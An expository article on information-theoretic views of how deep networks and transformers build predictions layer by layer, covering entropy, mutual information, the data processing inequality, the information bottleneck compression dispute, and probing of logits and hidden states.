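# Information-theoretic accounts of how deep networks build predictions layer by layer

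## What is measured when layers are said to reduce uncertainty

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into a prediction through a sequence of computations called layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from those the previous layer produced. The last layer yields a probability for every possible answer. Researchers often use information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, to describe what happens in between, and they commonly summarize their results by saying that layers reduce uncertainty about the answer.

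The claim that layers reduce uncertainty has at least three meanings. It can refer to the spread of the guesses decoded from a layer, to how uncertain an ideal observer of the layer would remain about the true answer, or to the variety of the activations themselves, without reference to answers. All three are called entropy, and in the same network one can fall while another rises.

### How a transformer produces a prediction

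In the simplest design, the layers form a chain. The first layer computes $z_1=f_1(x)$ from the input $x$, the second computes $z_2=f_2(z_1)$, and so on to the last. Once training has set these functions, a given input always produces the same activations. Each later layer depends on the input only through the layer before it.

Most recent experiments concern transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, go through its parts in the order of the computation. The text arrives as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a vector of $d$ numbers for each. From then on it keeps one vector at every token position, and every layer adds something to that vector. The running total at a position is the residual stream, a way of seeing the architecture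 that the primer takes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues' *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). If $h_i^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, the layer performs two additions:

$$m_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{\ell}(h_1^{\ell-1},\dots,h_i^{\ell-1}), \qquad h_i^{\ell} = m_i^{\ell} + \mathrm{FFN}^{\ell}(m_i^{\ell}).$$

Attention (Attn) moves information between positions. For position $i$, it computes a query vector from that position and a key vector from each position up to $i$. Each position's weight increases with the dot product of its key and the query, and the weights sum to one. The block then multiplies the vector at each position by its weight and by a learned matrix, and adds up the results. A layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel. The feed-forward block (FFN) works on each position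 separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

Every block adds to the stream, so the vector tends to get longer with depth. According to *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024), this growth is why the model has to normalise it. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) describes layer normalisation as subtracting the mean of the vector's entries, dividing by their standard deviation, then scaling and shifting each entry by learned constants. RMSNorm, a variant that needs less computation, leaves out the mean and the shift. Models also differ in where they normalise. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) reports that BERT, an early model that encodes whole sentences, normalises after each block, while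 its successor ModernBERT normalises before each block. The text generator GPT-J feeds the same normalised vector to its attention and feed-forward blocks in parallel. "The activation after layer ten" is therefore a slightly different object from one model to the next, which matters when comparing entropies across models.

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix that gives one score, or logit, per token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $s_v$ into probabilities, $e^{s_v}/\sum_u e^{s_u}$. Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens, *tea*, *coffee*, *water* and *milk*, with logits 1.39, 0.69, 0 and 0. The exponentials are about 4, 2, 1 and 1, so the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

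The residual stream has the same width at every layer, so a researcher can apply the final normalisation and unembedding to an earlier layer, a technique known as the logit lens. A readout is any distribution over answers decoded from an intermediate layer, by this or another method.

### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

The entropy of a distribution $p$ is

$$H(p)=\sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{1}{p(y)},$$

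in bits. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, explain it with a guessing game. Take a collection of sentences whose last word is *tea* half the time, *coffee* a quarter of the time, and *water* or *milk* an eighth each. A player who may ask only yes-or-no questions should start with "is it tea?", go on to "is it coffee?" and finish with "is it water?". The average number of questions is $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac14\cdot2+\tfrac18\cdot3+\tfrac18\cdot3=1.75$, which is exactly the entropy. (In general the best strategy needs between $H$ and $H+1$ questions.) Four equally likely words would have an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum for four, and a certain word has an entropy of zero.

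Only the list of probabilities enters the formula. If *milk* had probability 1/2 and *tea* 1/8, the entropy would still be 1.75 bits.

Cross-entropy brings in a second distribution. If the words follow $p$ but a model assigns them probabilities $q$, the model's cross-entropy is

$$H(p,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{1}{q(y)},$$

the average penalty when each word costs the logarithm of one over the probability that the model gave it. Language models learn by lowering this penalty on their training text. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the part of the penalty that comes from using the wrong distribution:

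$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}=H(p,q)-H(p).$$

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $q=p$. A model that gives each of the four words 1/4 has a cross-entropy of 2 bits on the sentences above, and so a divergence of 0.25 bits. A model that has the order backwards, with 1/8 for *tea* and for *coffee*, 1/4 for *water* and 1/2 for *milk*, has a cross-entropy of 2.625 bits and a divergence of 0.875 bits. The backwards model has lower entropy than the uniform one, 1.75 bits against 2, but makes worse predictions.

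### Information about the answer in an activation

So far nobody has looked inside the network. Let $Y$ be the true last word and $Z$ an activation, both varying from sentence to sentence. For each value $z$ there is a true distribution $p(y\mid z)$, the frequencies of the four words among all sentences that produce that activation. The conditional entropy $H(Y\mid Z)$ is the entropy of this distribution averaged over activations, and the mutual information is the drop from the original uncertainty:

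$$I(Y;Z)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid Z).$$

Suppose the activation shows only whether the word is *tea*. Half the time it is, and no uncertainty remains. The other half of the time, *coffee* has probability 1/2 and *water* and *milk* have 1/4 each, which gives an entropy of 1.5 bits. The conditional entropy is the average of these two cases, 0.75 bits, so the mutual information is $1.75-0.75=1$ bit.

Knowing $Z$ cannot raise the entropy of $Y$ on average, but Polyanskiy and Wu warn that it can in a particular case. If the word is *tea* in 97% of the sentences and each of three other words in 1%, the entropy is 0.24 bits. An activation that rules out *tea* leaves three equally likely words and raises the entropy to 1.58 bits. The observer has learned something important but is less certain than before. A rise in uncertainty on one sentence therefore doesn't show that a layer has lost information.

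The data processing inequality concerns what happens when one computes something further from $Z$. If $Y$ and a later variable $Z'$ are connected only through $Z$, then

$$I(Y;Z')\le I(Y;Z).$$

With the original frequencies, if one layer's activations separate three cases, *tea*, *coffee*, and "either *water* or *milk*", they have 1.5 bits of mutual information with the word. If the next layer maps the second and third cases to the same activation, 1 bit remains, and no later layer that works only from that activation can recover the other half bit.

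In a transformer, each layer state (the activations of one layer at all token positions) is a function of the one before it, so the conditional entropy of the answer given the layer state cannot fall with depth. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) similarly concluded in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that BERT's vectors cannot hold more information about a word's grammatical role than the sentence itself does. However, attention can bring information from other positions into the residual stream at a single position, so the last position's vector may well hold more information about the answer from layer to layer.

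A layer can add a vector that cancels part of what the stream already holds, and the inequality permits this loss of information. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore goes too far when it describes addition as ensuring that the stream preserves information.

### Three quantities called entropy

With these definitions the three meanings come apart.

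Readout entropy is the entropy of the distribution that a readout gives at one layer for one token. Computing it takes a single run of the model and doesn't require knowing the right answer. In *Entropy-Lens*, Ali, Caso and colleagues (2026) compute it at every layer. They value it partly because it ignores the identity of the tokens, since a vocabulary has no natural order and averages and variances over it make little sense. Because it ignores token identity, it also can't be used to tell whether the favoured token is the right one.

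The conditional entropy $H(Y\mid Z)$ is defined for a layer over a whole population of inputs. It depends on the true frequencies $p(y\mid z)$, which no one knows for a real language model, so researchers can only estimate or bound it.

Activation diversity depends on how many different activations a layer produces and how evenly it uses them, not on the answers. Researchers often compute it from the similarities between activations, as matrix-based entropy does. Suppose there are sixteen equally frequent prompts, one for each combination of four answers and four languages. A layer that keeps only the language and a layer that keeps only the answer each produce four distinct activations, so both have an activation entropy of 2 bits. However, the conditional entropy of the answer given the activation is 2 bits in the language layer and zero in the answer layer.

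### The identity that links readouts to conditional entropy

A decoder is any rule that assigns probabilities $q(y\mid z)$ to the answers when it receives the activation $z$. The logit lens is one; a small network that someone trains for the purpose, called a probe, is another. To find its expected cross-entropy, multiply and divide by the true probability inside the logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{q(Y\mid Z)}\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{p(Y\mid Z)}\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{p(Y\mid Z)}{q(Y\mid Z)}\right].$$

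The first term on the right is $H(Y\mid Z)$. The second is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the decoder's, averaged over activations. So

$$\text{cross-entropy of the decoder}=H(Y\mid Z)+\mathbb{E}_Z\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid Z)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid Z)\big)\big].$$

The divergence is never negative, so any decoder's cross-entropy is an upper bound on the conditional entropy. Pimentel and colleagues derive the identity in this setting and conclude that one should use the best-performing probe available, however complex, because a smaller error gives a tighter bound. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) also estimates conditional entropies from the loss of trained probes on test data. Its estimates depend on training the probes to convergence and choosing a good probe family.

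The difference between two decoders' cross-entropies is harder to interpret than a single bound, because it mixes the difference in conditional entropy with the difference between the decoders' errors. Pimentel and colleagues note that their estimate of how much BERT's context-dependent vectors add to a baseline can be negative, although the true quantity cannot.

The identity also limits the possible explanations for a falling curve. Suppose the cross-entropy of a readout drops from layer 10 to layer 20. If $Z$ is the full layer state, the conditional entropy cannot have fallen, by the data processing inequality. The whole drop must then come from the error term, which means the true and decoded distributions have moved closer together. If $Z$ is only the vector at the last position, part of the drop may come from information that attention has carried there.

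The identity does not include readout entropy. A decoder can have any level of confidence, whatever the activation contains. The table shows this, in bits, for four equally frequent words and a decoder that assigns either 97% probability to one word and 1% to each of the others, or 25% to every word.

| Activation and decoder | Readout entropy | Conditional entropy | Average KL error | Cross-entropy |
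|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation determines the word; 97% on the right word | 0.24 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Activation determines the word; 97% on a wrong word | 0.24 | 0 | 6.64 | 6.64 |
| Activation determines the word; 25% on each word | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Activation unrelated to the word; always 97% on *tea* | 0.24 | 2.00 | 2.99 | 4.99 |

In the last row, the readout gives almost all the probability to one word, although an ideal observer could learn nothing about the word from the same activation. In the third row, the activation contains all the information needed to identify the word, but the decoder extracts none of it.

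Readout entropy carries information about the answer if the decoder is calibrated, meaning that among all cases where it gives a particular set of probabilities, the answers occur with those frequencies. Its average entropy then equals its cross-entropy, which is an upper bound on the conditional entropy. Calibration has to be checked against true answers. A model's final output may be fairly well calibrated on ordinary text because training rewards calibration, but a logit-lens readout from layer 10 had no such training.

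Even at the last layer, uncertainty about the next token can differ from uncertainty about the answer to a question. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave language models short family stories that end in an unfinished sentence, such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's", and applied the logit lens at every layer. On stories that required ten steps of kinship reasoning, Phi-4-Reasoning had the right relation as its top token up to 50% of the time at intermediate layers but only 10% of the time at the last layer, where the top token was often a blank of underscores. The researchers suspect that later training had accustomed the model to a different prompt format. A blank is a reasonable prediction of how such a text continues, and the entropy of the final distribution measures uncertainty about that continuation rather than about how Juan is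 related to Kenneth.

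## The information bottleneck and the dispute over compression

By the data processing inequality, no layer's state can hold more information about the input than the state of the layer before it. According to the information bottleneck theory of deep learning, a network works well on new inputs because its layers discard irrelevant information. For example, most of the information in a photograph, such as the lighting and the background, is irrelevant to whether it shows a cat. Experiments from 2017 seemed to show networks discarding irrelevant information as they learned. The dispute that followed was largely about how to measure the information in a layer.

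### The bottleneck objective

Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek devised the information bottleneck in 1999 as a general method of compression. Given an input $X$ and a label $Y$, it looks for a representation $Z$, computed from $X$ alone, that minimises

$$I(X;Z)-\beta\, I(Z;Y).$$

The first term measures how much information the representation retains about the input, and the second measures how much it contains about the label. One bit of information about the label offsets $\beta$ bits about the input.

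In the earlier example, sixteen prompts combine four answers with four languages. If the label is the answer, a representation that retains the whole prompt has 4 bits of information about the input and 2 bits about the label, so it scores $4-2\beta$. Retaining only the answer scores $2-2\beta$, retaining only the language scores 2, and retaining nothing scores 0. The lowest score is best, so the best choice is to retain only the answer when $\beta$ is above 1 and nothing when it is below 1. Statisticians call the answer-only representation a minimal sufficient statistic, because it keeps all of the prompt's information about the answer and no coarser representation does. If the label depends on the input only probabilistically, the change is more gradual, and the best representation keeps finer distinctions as $\beta$ rises. The best achievable combinations of information about the input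 and information about the label then form a curve called the bottleneck bound.

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied this objective to the layers of a network. They argued that each layer should keep as much information about the label as possible, because later layers can't recover what is lost, while keeping as little as possible about the preceding layer. In their view, each layer describes the input more coarsely than the one before it, and moving to a deeper layer corresponds to lowering $\beta$.

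They also argued that a network must compress in order to generalise, that is, to do well on inputs outside its training data. The label information in a representation, as measured on $n$ training examples, can differ from its true value by at most an amount of order $K|\mathcal{Y}|/\sqrt{n}$, where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of labels and $K$ is the effective number of distinct representations, roughly $2^{I(X;Z)}$. Removing one bit of input information halves $K$, which tightens the bound as much as quadrupling the number of examples. This suggests that compression could help, but it doesn't establish that compression is necessary. The bound only limits how large the error can be, so a network with a complicated representation may still generalise well despite its weaker guarantee.

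### The information plane and the 2017 experiments

The information plane is a graph with $I(X;Z)$ on the horizontal axis and $I(Z;Y)$ on the vertical axis. Each point is one layer at one moment of training. Joining the points of all the layers in order at one moment shows the change over depth, and the data processing inequality forces this path to run down and to the left. Following a single layer through training shows the change over training, and the inequality does not constrain the direction of this path. In the dispute, "compression" means that a layer has less information about the input late in training than it had earlier.

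Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, used a task small enough to enumerate every input. Each input is a string of 12 binary digits, giving $2^{12}=4{,}096$ equally likely patterns. A fixed rule gives each pattern a probability of belonging to one of two classes, and the pattern provides about 0.99 bits of information about its class. The networks had up to seven hidden layers, narrowing from 12 neurons to 2, and used the tanh function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1 and flattens out at both ends. To estimate mutual information, the researchers divided this range into 30 equal bins and replaced each activation with its bin. They did this for 50 networks, each with its own random starting weights and random training sample.

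During the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers' information about the label rose. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this the fitting phase. It was followed by what they called the compression phase, thousands of epochs in which the layers' information about the input fell. The 50 networks followed similar paths, and their trained layers ended close to the bottleneck bound. Label information mostly kept rising during compression when the networks trained on 85% of the patterns, but it fell when they trained on only 5%, so even in these first experiments compression did not always help.

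Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which computes each change to the weights from a small random batch of examples. Early in training, different batches push the weights in largely the same direction. Once the error is small, the differences between batches become larger than the average change, and the weights drift almost at random among values that keep the error low. In these networks the switch came at about epoch 350, when the paths in the information plane also turned. The two researchers argued that random drift favours weights that leave the most uncertainty about the input, and so reduces $I(X;Z)$.

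The theory claimed that training has a fitting phase followed by a compression phase, that compression causes networks to generalise, and that the randomness of training causes compression.

### Why the exact mutual information stays constant

Because an ordinary trained network is deterministic, the conditional entropy $H(Z\mid X)$ is zero, and

$$I(X;Z)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid X)=H(Z).$$

With 4,096 equally likely patterns, this entropy depends only on how many patterns share the same activations, and in a tanh network practically none do. Each neuron applies tanh to a weighted sum of its inputs. Two different patterns have the same sum only if the weights satisfy an exact equation, which weights that start from random values almost never do. Because tanh is strictly increasing, different sums give different activations. The first layer therefore has 4,096 distinct activation vectors, and the same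 reasoning applies to each later layer, even one with only two neurons.

The mutual information with the input is therefore $\log_2 4096=12$ bits in every layer, before, during and after training. The information about the label is also constant, at $I(X;Y)$. If the inputs vary continuously, so do the activations. Recording an activation to one more binary digit then adds roughly one more bit of information about the input, without limit, so the mutual information is infinite.

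Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that the changes in the 2017 graphs must be estimation errors. When they recalculated the curves with smaller and smaller bins, the curves approached a flat line at the entropy of the input. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so two patterns can occasionally have identical activations, but bins as wide as one thirtieth of the range merge far more of them.

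The binned estimate measures the entropy of the bins, $H(\mathrm{Bin}(Z))$. It is high when the activations spread over many bins and low when they concentrate in a few, so Goldfeld and colleagues describe it as a measure of clustering. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had pointed out that mutual information doesn't distinguish a simple deterministic rule from an arbitrary one, and suggested adding a little noise to make it sensitive to the difference. Binning acts much like added noise. However, each layer of the network receives the exact activations of the previous layer, not the binned values.

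The result also depends on the scale of the activations. Geiger (2020) notes in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* that enlarging the bins has the same effect as shrinking the activations. Suppose a neuron has activations of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 on four equally likely inputs, the first two from one class and the last two from another, and the bins are 0.5 wide. The neuron uses the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged, so doubling its bias and incoming weights doubles its activations. Halving its outgoing weights then keeps the network's predictions the same on every input. The table gives the information in bits.

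| Scale | Activations | Bins occupied | Binned information about the input | Binned information about the class | Exact information about the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 0.05, 0.15, 0.3, 0.45 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Original | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Doubled | 0.2, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

If the scale shrank during training, a researcher using these bins would report compression, and even that the neuron no longer carried information about the class. The same error can occur from one layer to the next. If one layer has the original activations and the next doubles them, the binned information about the input rises from 1 bit to 2, although the exact information cannot increase under the data processing inequality. Geiger warns that estimates need not obey this inequality. Estimators that add Gaussian noise of a fixed size have the same weakness, with the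 standard deviation of the noise in place of the bin width.

### Whether training has two phases

Saxe, Bansal, Dapello and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the 2017 experiment with the original code and saw the same compression. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, which is much more common in practice, and divided the range of activations into 100 bins. Information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. They found the same contrast between tanh and ReLU with a different estimator and larger networks trained to recognise handwritten digits.

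A model with a single hidden neuron shows where the contrast comes from. The neuron multiplies a normally distributed input by a weight and applies either tanh or ReLU. With tanh and a very small weight, all the activations lie near zero and share a few bins. As the weight grows, they spread out and the binned information rises. With a very large weight, almost every activation is close to −1 or 1, which leaves two bins in use and about 1 bit of information. With ReLU, half the inputs give zero, but the activations for the other half spread further apart as the weight grows, so the information keeps rising. Tanh networks usually start with small weights that grow during training, and this growth alone produces an apparent fitting phase followed by an apparent compression phase.

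*Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2021) recounts a heated exchange over the critique by Saxe and colleagues. While the critique was under review, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied publicly that Saxe and colleagues did not know how to estimate mutual information, and presented a ReLU network that did show both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still found no compression.

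One objection to the critique, about its choice of bins, was technically sound. Saxe and colleagues had set the bins for ReLU networks by the largest activation in any layer at any time in training. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, found that the largest activations in different layers and epochs could differ by a factor of a hundred, so nearly every activation in some layers fell into the lowest bin. They instead chose new bins for each layer and epoch, with the same number of distinct activation values in every bin. In the example above, two such bins would give 1 bit at all three scales.

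With these adaptive bins, some ReLU networks compressed. Others with the same design but different starting weights only fitted, or their hidden layers barely changed. Compression sometimes came before fitting. Averaged over 50 networks, the ReLU curves were nearly flat. Several other functions that do not flatten out at both ends, including ELU and Swish, produced compression on average, so saturation is not the only cause. But an adaptive bin still merges activations that the network keeps apart, so these results also describe clustering.

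One way to make the mutual information exact and still able to change is to add noise to the network itself. Goldfeld and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the neurons during both training and use, which made nearby activations hard to distinguish. On handwritten digits, the networks made about 50 errors on the validation images with or without small amounts of noise. In a noisy version of the 2017 tanh network, information about the input first rose as the activations moved apart, then fell as inputs of the same class gathered in the same corners of the activation space. When the researchers added a penalty that kept the weights from growing, both the clusters and the compression disappeared. A purely linear network also compressed, because its layers projected the inputs onto fewer dimensions.

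Lorenzen and colleagues rounded the activations during training, so that each neuron had only a small number of possible values and the next layer received the rounded value. They therefore calculated the information that was available to the rest of the network. Every layer had a fitting phase. The output layer compressed in all their experiments, but the only hidden layer that compressed was the last one in tanh networks. No hidden layer compressed in ReLU networks. In networks with many neurons per layer, even coarse rounding lost no information and there was nothing to compress. These results are exact for rounded networks, and they support part of each side's case because they show that compression can be real but is not a general feature of training.

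The wider literature is similarly mixed. Of the twenty sets of experiments in Geiger's review, six showed compression, five did not, and nine gave inconsistent results. One of the five came from a later study that Shwartz-Ziv co-wrote, on infinitely wide networks for which the mutual information can be calculated.

### Whether compression causes generalisation and noise causes compression

If compression caused generalisation, networks that compress should generalise better than those that don't. Saxe and colleagues found examples of all four combinations. Tanh networks compressed and generalised when trained on most of the patterns, but compressed and overfitted (did worse on new inputs than on the training data) when trained on 30% of them. ReLU networks generalised without compressing. Linear networks did not compress either, and they generalised well or overfitted badly depending on the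 training conditions. The linear case is especially clear because the researchers could calculate the information from a formula, assuming a fixed amount of noise, instead of estimating it with bins.

Goldfeld and colleagues also saw compression and test performance separate within one network design. Their unpenalised tanh network reached 97% accuracy on test data, and two of its layers were still compressing while its test loss got worse. The penalised network, which didn't compress, reached 98%. Chelombiev and colleagues found no significant correlation between accuracy and compression in the hidden layers, though they did find one in the output layer. They also found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, produced compression in ReLU networks and prevented overfitting. However, the penalty could cause each effect separately, since it keeps activations small and close together,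 which makes compression more likely when it is measured by binning. Geiger judges the evidence against a causal link more convincing than the evidence for one.

The idea behind the claim is still reasonable, since a network that has to ignore part of its input should end up with less information about that part. Saxe and colleagues tested this with a linear network that had 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones. Information about the irrelevant inputs rose and then fell, while information about the relevant ones increased. The network discarded the irrelevant information during fitting rather than in a later phase. Total information about the input, $I(X;Z)$, did not fall, so measuring it alone would not have revealed this loss.

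The claim about noise failed a more direct test, in which Saxe and colleagues trained networks on the full data set at every step to remove all randomness from the updates. Tanh networks compressed as much as before, and ReLU networks still did not compress. The switch to noisy gradients also occurred in networks that never compressed. Saxe and colleagues also found a gap in the theoretical argument. Random drift may maximise the entropy of the weights across many training runs, but the argument does not connect this to $H(X\mid Z)$, the uncertainty about the input given the activations of one trained network.

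### Compression during the training of language models

Binning each neuron separately doesn't work for large networks, because almost every input gets its own combination of bins. Goldfeld and colleagues found this for 10,000 images in a convolutional network for handwritten digits, in every layer and throughout training, even with only two bins per neuron. A language model has thousands of numbers in each activation vector, so researchers need a coarser estimator.

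Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, use an estimator that depends only on the direction of each vector. They rescale every residual-stream vector to length one and compare it with 100 reference points chosen at random on the unit sphere. A softmax over the similarities assigns each point a weight, with the nearest points getting the most. Averaging these weights over all tokens gives a distribution over the 100 points, and its entropy measures how widely the vectors spread. To estimate $I(X;Z)$, they subtract from this entropy the average entropy among vectors that share the current token, or the last two, three or four tokens. For $I(Z;Y)$, they do the same with the tokens that follow. They then average over all layers, so the results show change over training but not over depth.

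Conklin and colleagues mainly studied OLMo2, a family of language models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. On 10,000 samples of web text, information about the current token and information about the next token both rose early in the training of the 7-billion-parameter model. As its prediction loss began to level off, information about the current token fell while information about the next token held steady. When the researchers used longer stretches of text instead of single tokens, both quantities fell. The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar path, but the 1-billion-parameter model fitted and then fluctuated without compressing. The larger of two models from another family, Pythia, was still in its expansion phase late in training, which they attribute to too little training data.

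They also compared the information in 47 finished models with the models' scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Models with less information about the current token tended to score higher ($r=-0.38$), while information about the next token alone did not correlate significantly with scores ($r=0.08$). The ratio of next-token to current-token information correlated with scores at $r=0.52$, but it did not predict how well models follow instructions ($r=0.07$). Information about which of two replies people prefer had a stronger correlation with scores ($r=0.76$).

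Conklin and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that training brings language models close to optimal compression. They could not compute the bottleneck bound for vocabularies above about 50,000 tokens, so they use the line $I(X;Z)=I(Z;Y)$ instead, which they acknowledge is generally looser. The line also relies on the data processing inequality, which does not apply when $X$ is just the current token, because the activation also contains information from earlier tokens. A model's distance from the line is therefore a useful summary of its activations but not a measure of how far it is from the best possible compression.

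The estimator also has the problem of determinism. In vectors this large, different texts almost certainly produce different activations, so the exact information about the current token hardly changes. The researchers say that their figures are suitable for comparing models on the same data but are not estimates of the true entropy. The estimator does improve on fixed bins, because it ignores length and is therefore unaffected by rescaling a whole vector. The experiments show that, late in training, the directions of the vectors depend less on the current token. Whether this makes models better is unknown, since the 47 models also differ in size, data and training methods.

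### Irrelevant information that reaches the output

The original theory also predicted that the last layer would retain little about the input except what bears on the answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much remains in three models that take both images and text. They showed each model a computer-generated scene of three to ten objects and asked for a one-word answer to a question such as whether it contained a blue sphere. They then trained linear probes to recover other facts about the scene from the hidden states and from the final logits. Such probes measure a form of usable information, and the activations may contain more than the probes can recover.

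The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The first three columns show the probes' accuracy on properties of the object in the question, and the last shows their average error in counting the other objects. One row uses a tuned lens to obtain logits for "yes" and "no" at every layer. A tuned lens passes each activation through an affine map trained for that layer before reading it out.

| What the probe receives | Colour | Shape | Size | Error in count of other objects |
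|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 12% | 33% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Best hidden layer | 85% | 100% | 89% | 0.60 |
| Tuned-lens "yes" and "no" logits from every layer | 62% | 93% | 81% | 1.13 |
| Final logits, top 2 | 14% | 37% | 56% | 1.78 |
| Final logits, twice as many as there are layers | 85% | 98% | 81% | 1.27 |
| Final logits, 15 times as many as there are layers | 85% | 100% | 87% | 0.84 |

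The top two logits, usually those for "yes" and "no", reveal very little about the scene. But the rest of the output contains much that the answer doesn't require, including properties the question never mentioned. With twice as many final logits as layers, the probe recovers the colour of the object in question as well as it does from the best hidden layer. The probes do less well on the other objects in the scene, so the final logits contain more information about the object in question. A probe identified the colour 48% of the time even from just the 20 highest logits, which some commercial services reveal to users.

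The researchers also added visual noise to the images, which makes the models switch from "yes" to "no". They write that a probe can accurately predict the noise level from the top two logits, but its error was 0.78 against a baseline of 1.00, which is a weak signal. The error fell to 0.10 when the probe used the logits for all the variants of "yes" and "no", such as different capitalisations.

These results do not fit the view that layers discard everything except the answer. One possible defence is that colour is irrelevant only to this question. Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model has to support follow-up questions and other unspecified tasks, so it is unclear what the label $Y$ in the bottleneck objective should be. This could explain why the earlier layers retain the colour, since later tokens can retrieve it through attention. It doesn't explain why the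 final logits retain it, because in a standard transformer no later token attends to the output of the last layer. A likelier reason is that the training loss penalises giving the correct next token too little probability, but not retaining information about the input. Small differences among the logits of very unlikely tokens barely affect the loss, so training does little to remove them.

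## What later layers can add: usable information

By the data processing inequality, a layer state's information about the answer cannot increase with depth. Yet answers usually become easier to decode in later layers. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio trained a linear classifier on each layer of deep image networks and found that the classes became easier to separate with depth (recounted in Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, 2026). Such a gain can occur because attention brings information to the position being decoded, or because computation puts information into a form that a simple decoder can use.

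### Information that arrives at one token position

Researchers often decode a transformer's answer from the vector at the last token position, not from the whole layer state. *Sightline* (2026) notes that attention is the only operation in a standard transformer that moves information between positions. Attention computes the new vector at a position partly from the vectors at other positions, so the data processing inequality does not apply to one position on its own.

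Suppose a prompt has two independent tokens, $a$ and $b$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The answer $y$ is 1 if the tokens differ and 0 if they match. Before the first layer, the vector at the second position contains only $b$, which gives no information about the answer. Attention then copies $a$ into that vector, which now determines the answer. Finally, a feed-forward block with two ReLU neurons computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$, which equals $y$, and adds the result to the stream. The example leaves out normalisation. The table gives the information about the answer at each stage, in bits.

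| Stage | Vector at the second position | Information in the whole layer state | Information in the second vector | Information a linear decoder can use from the second vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before attention | $(b,0,0)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After attention | $(b,a,0)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After the feed-forward block | $(b,a,y)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A linear decoder takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and converts it into a probability. No weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ is high for both mismatched pairs and low for both matched ones. After attention, a linear decoder can therefore do no better than give each answer a probability of 1/2.

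Even with residual connections, the layers form the chain that the inequality relies on if the layer state includes the residual stream at every position. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the stream is the only channel through which a transformer's components communicate, so an early layer's contribution can reach a later block only as part of the current total. *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the layers as only approximately a chain, because what one layer adds to the stream remains there for all later layers. It therefore allows information about the input to rise slightly from one layer to the next, which is unnecessary when the layer state includes the full stream.

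The chain does break if a researcher records only what each layer adds. In the example, the feed-forward block adds $y$. The next block could add a copy of $a$, which is still in the stream but cannot be computed from $y$ alone.

Arriving information probably explains only an early part of the gain with depth. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that different prompts almost surely produce different final vectors at the last position of a standard text-generating transformer. The squared distance between two prompts' vectors is a smooth function of the model's weights, of a kind that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. Some weights do separate the two prompts, so random starting weights separate them with probability one, and the proof shows that gradient descent preserves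 this. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models, including checks of the intermediate layers in GPT-2 and Gemma 3, and found no two identical vectors.

A single vector may thus identify the whole prompt long before the last layer, and with it everything that anyone could infer from the prompt about the answer. However, computing the prompt from that vector can be difficult. Nikolaou and colleagues propose an algorithm that recovers the text from left to right, trying possible tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed vector. It needs the vectors at all positions, and they leave an efficient method that uses only the last vector to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) similarly observes that the recovery problem has only one correct solution, which is difficult to compute.

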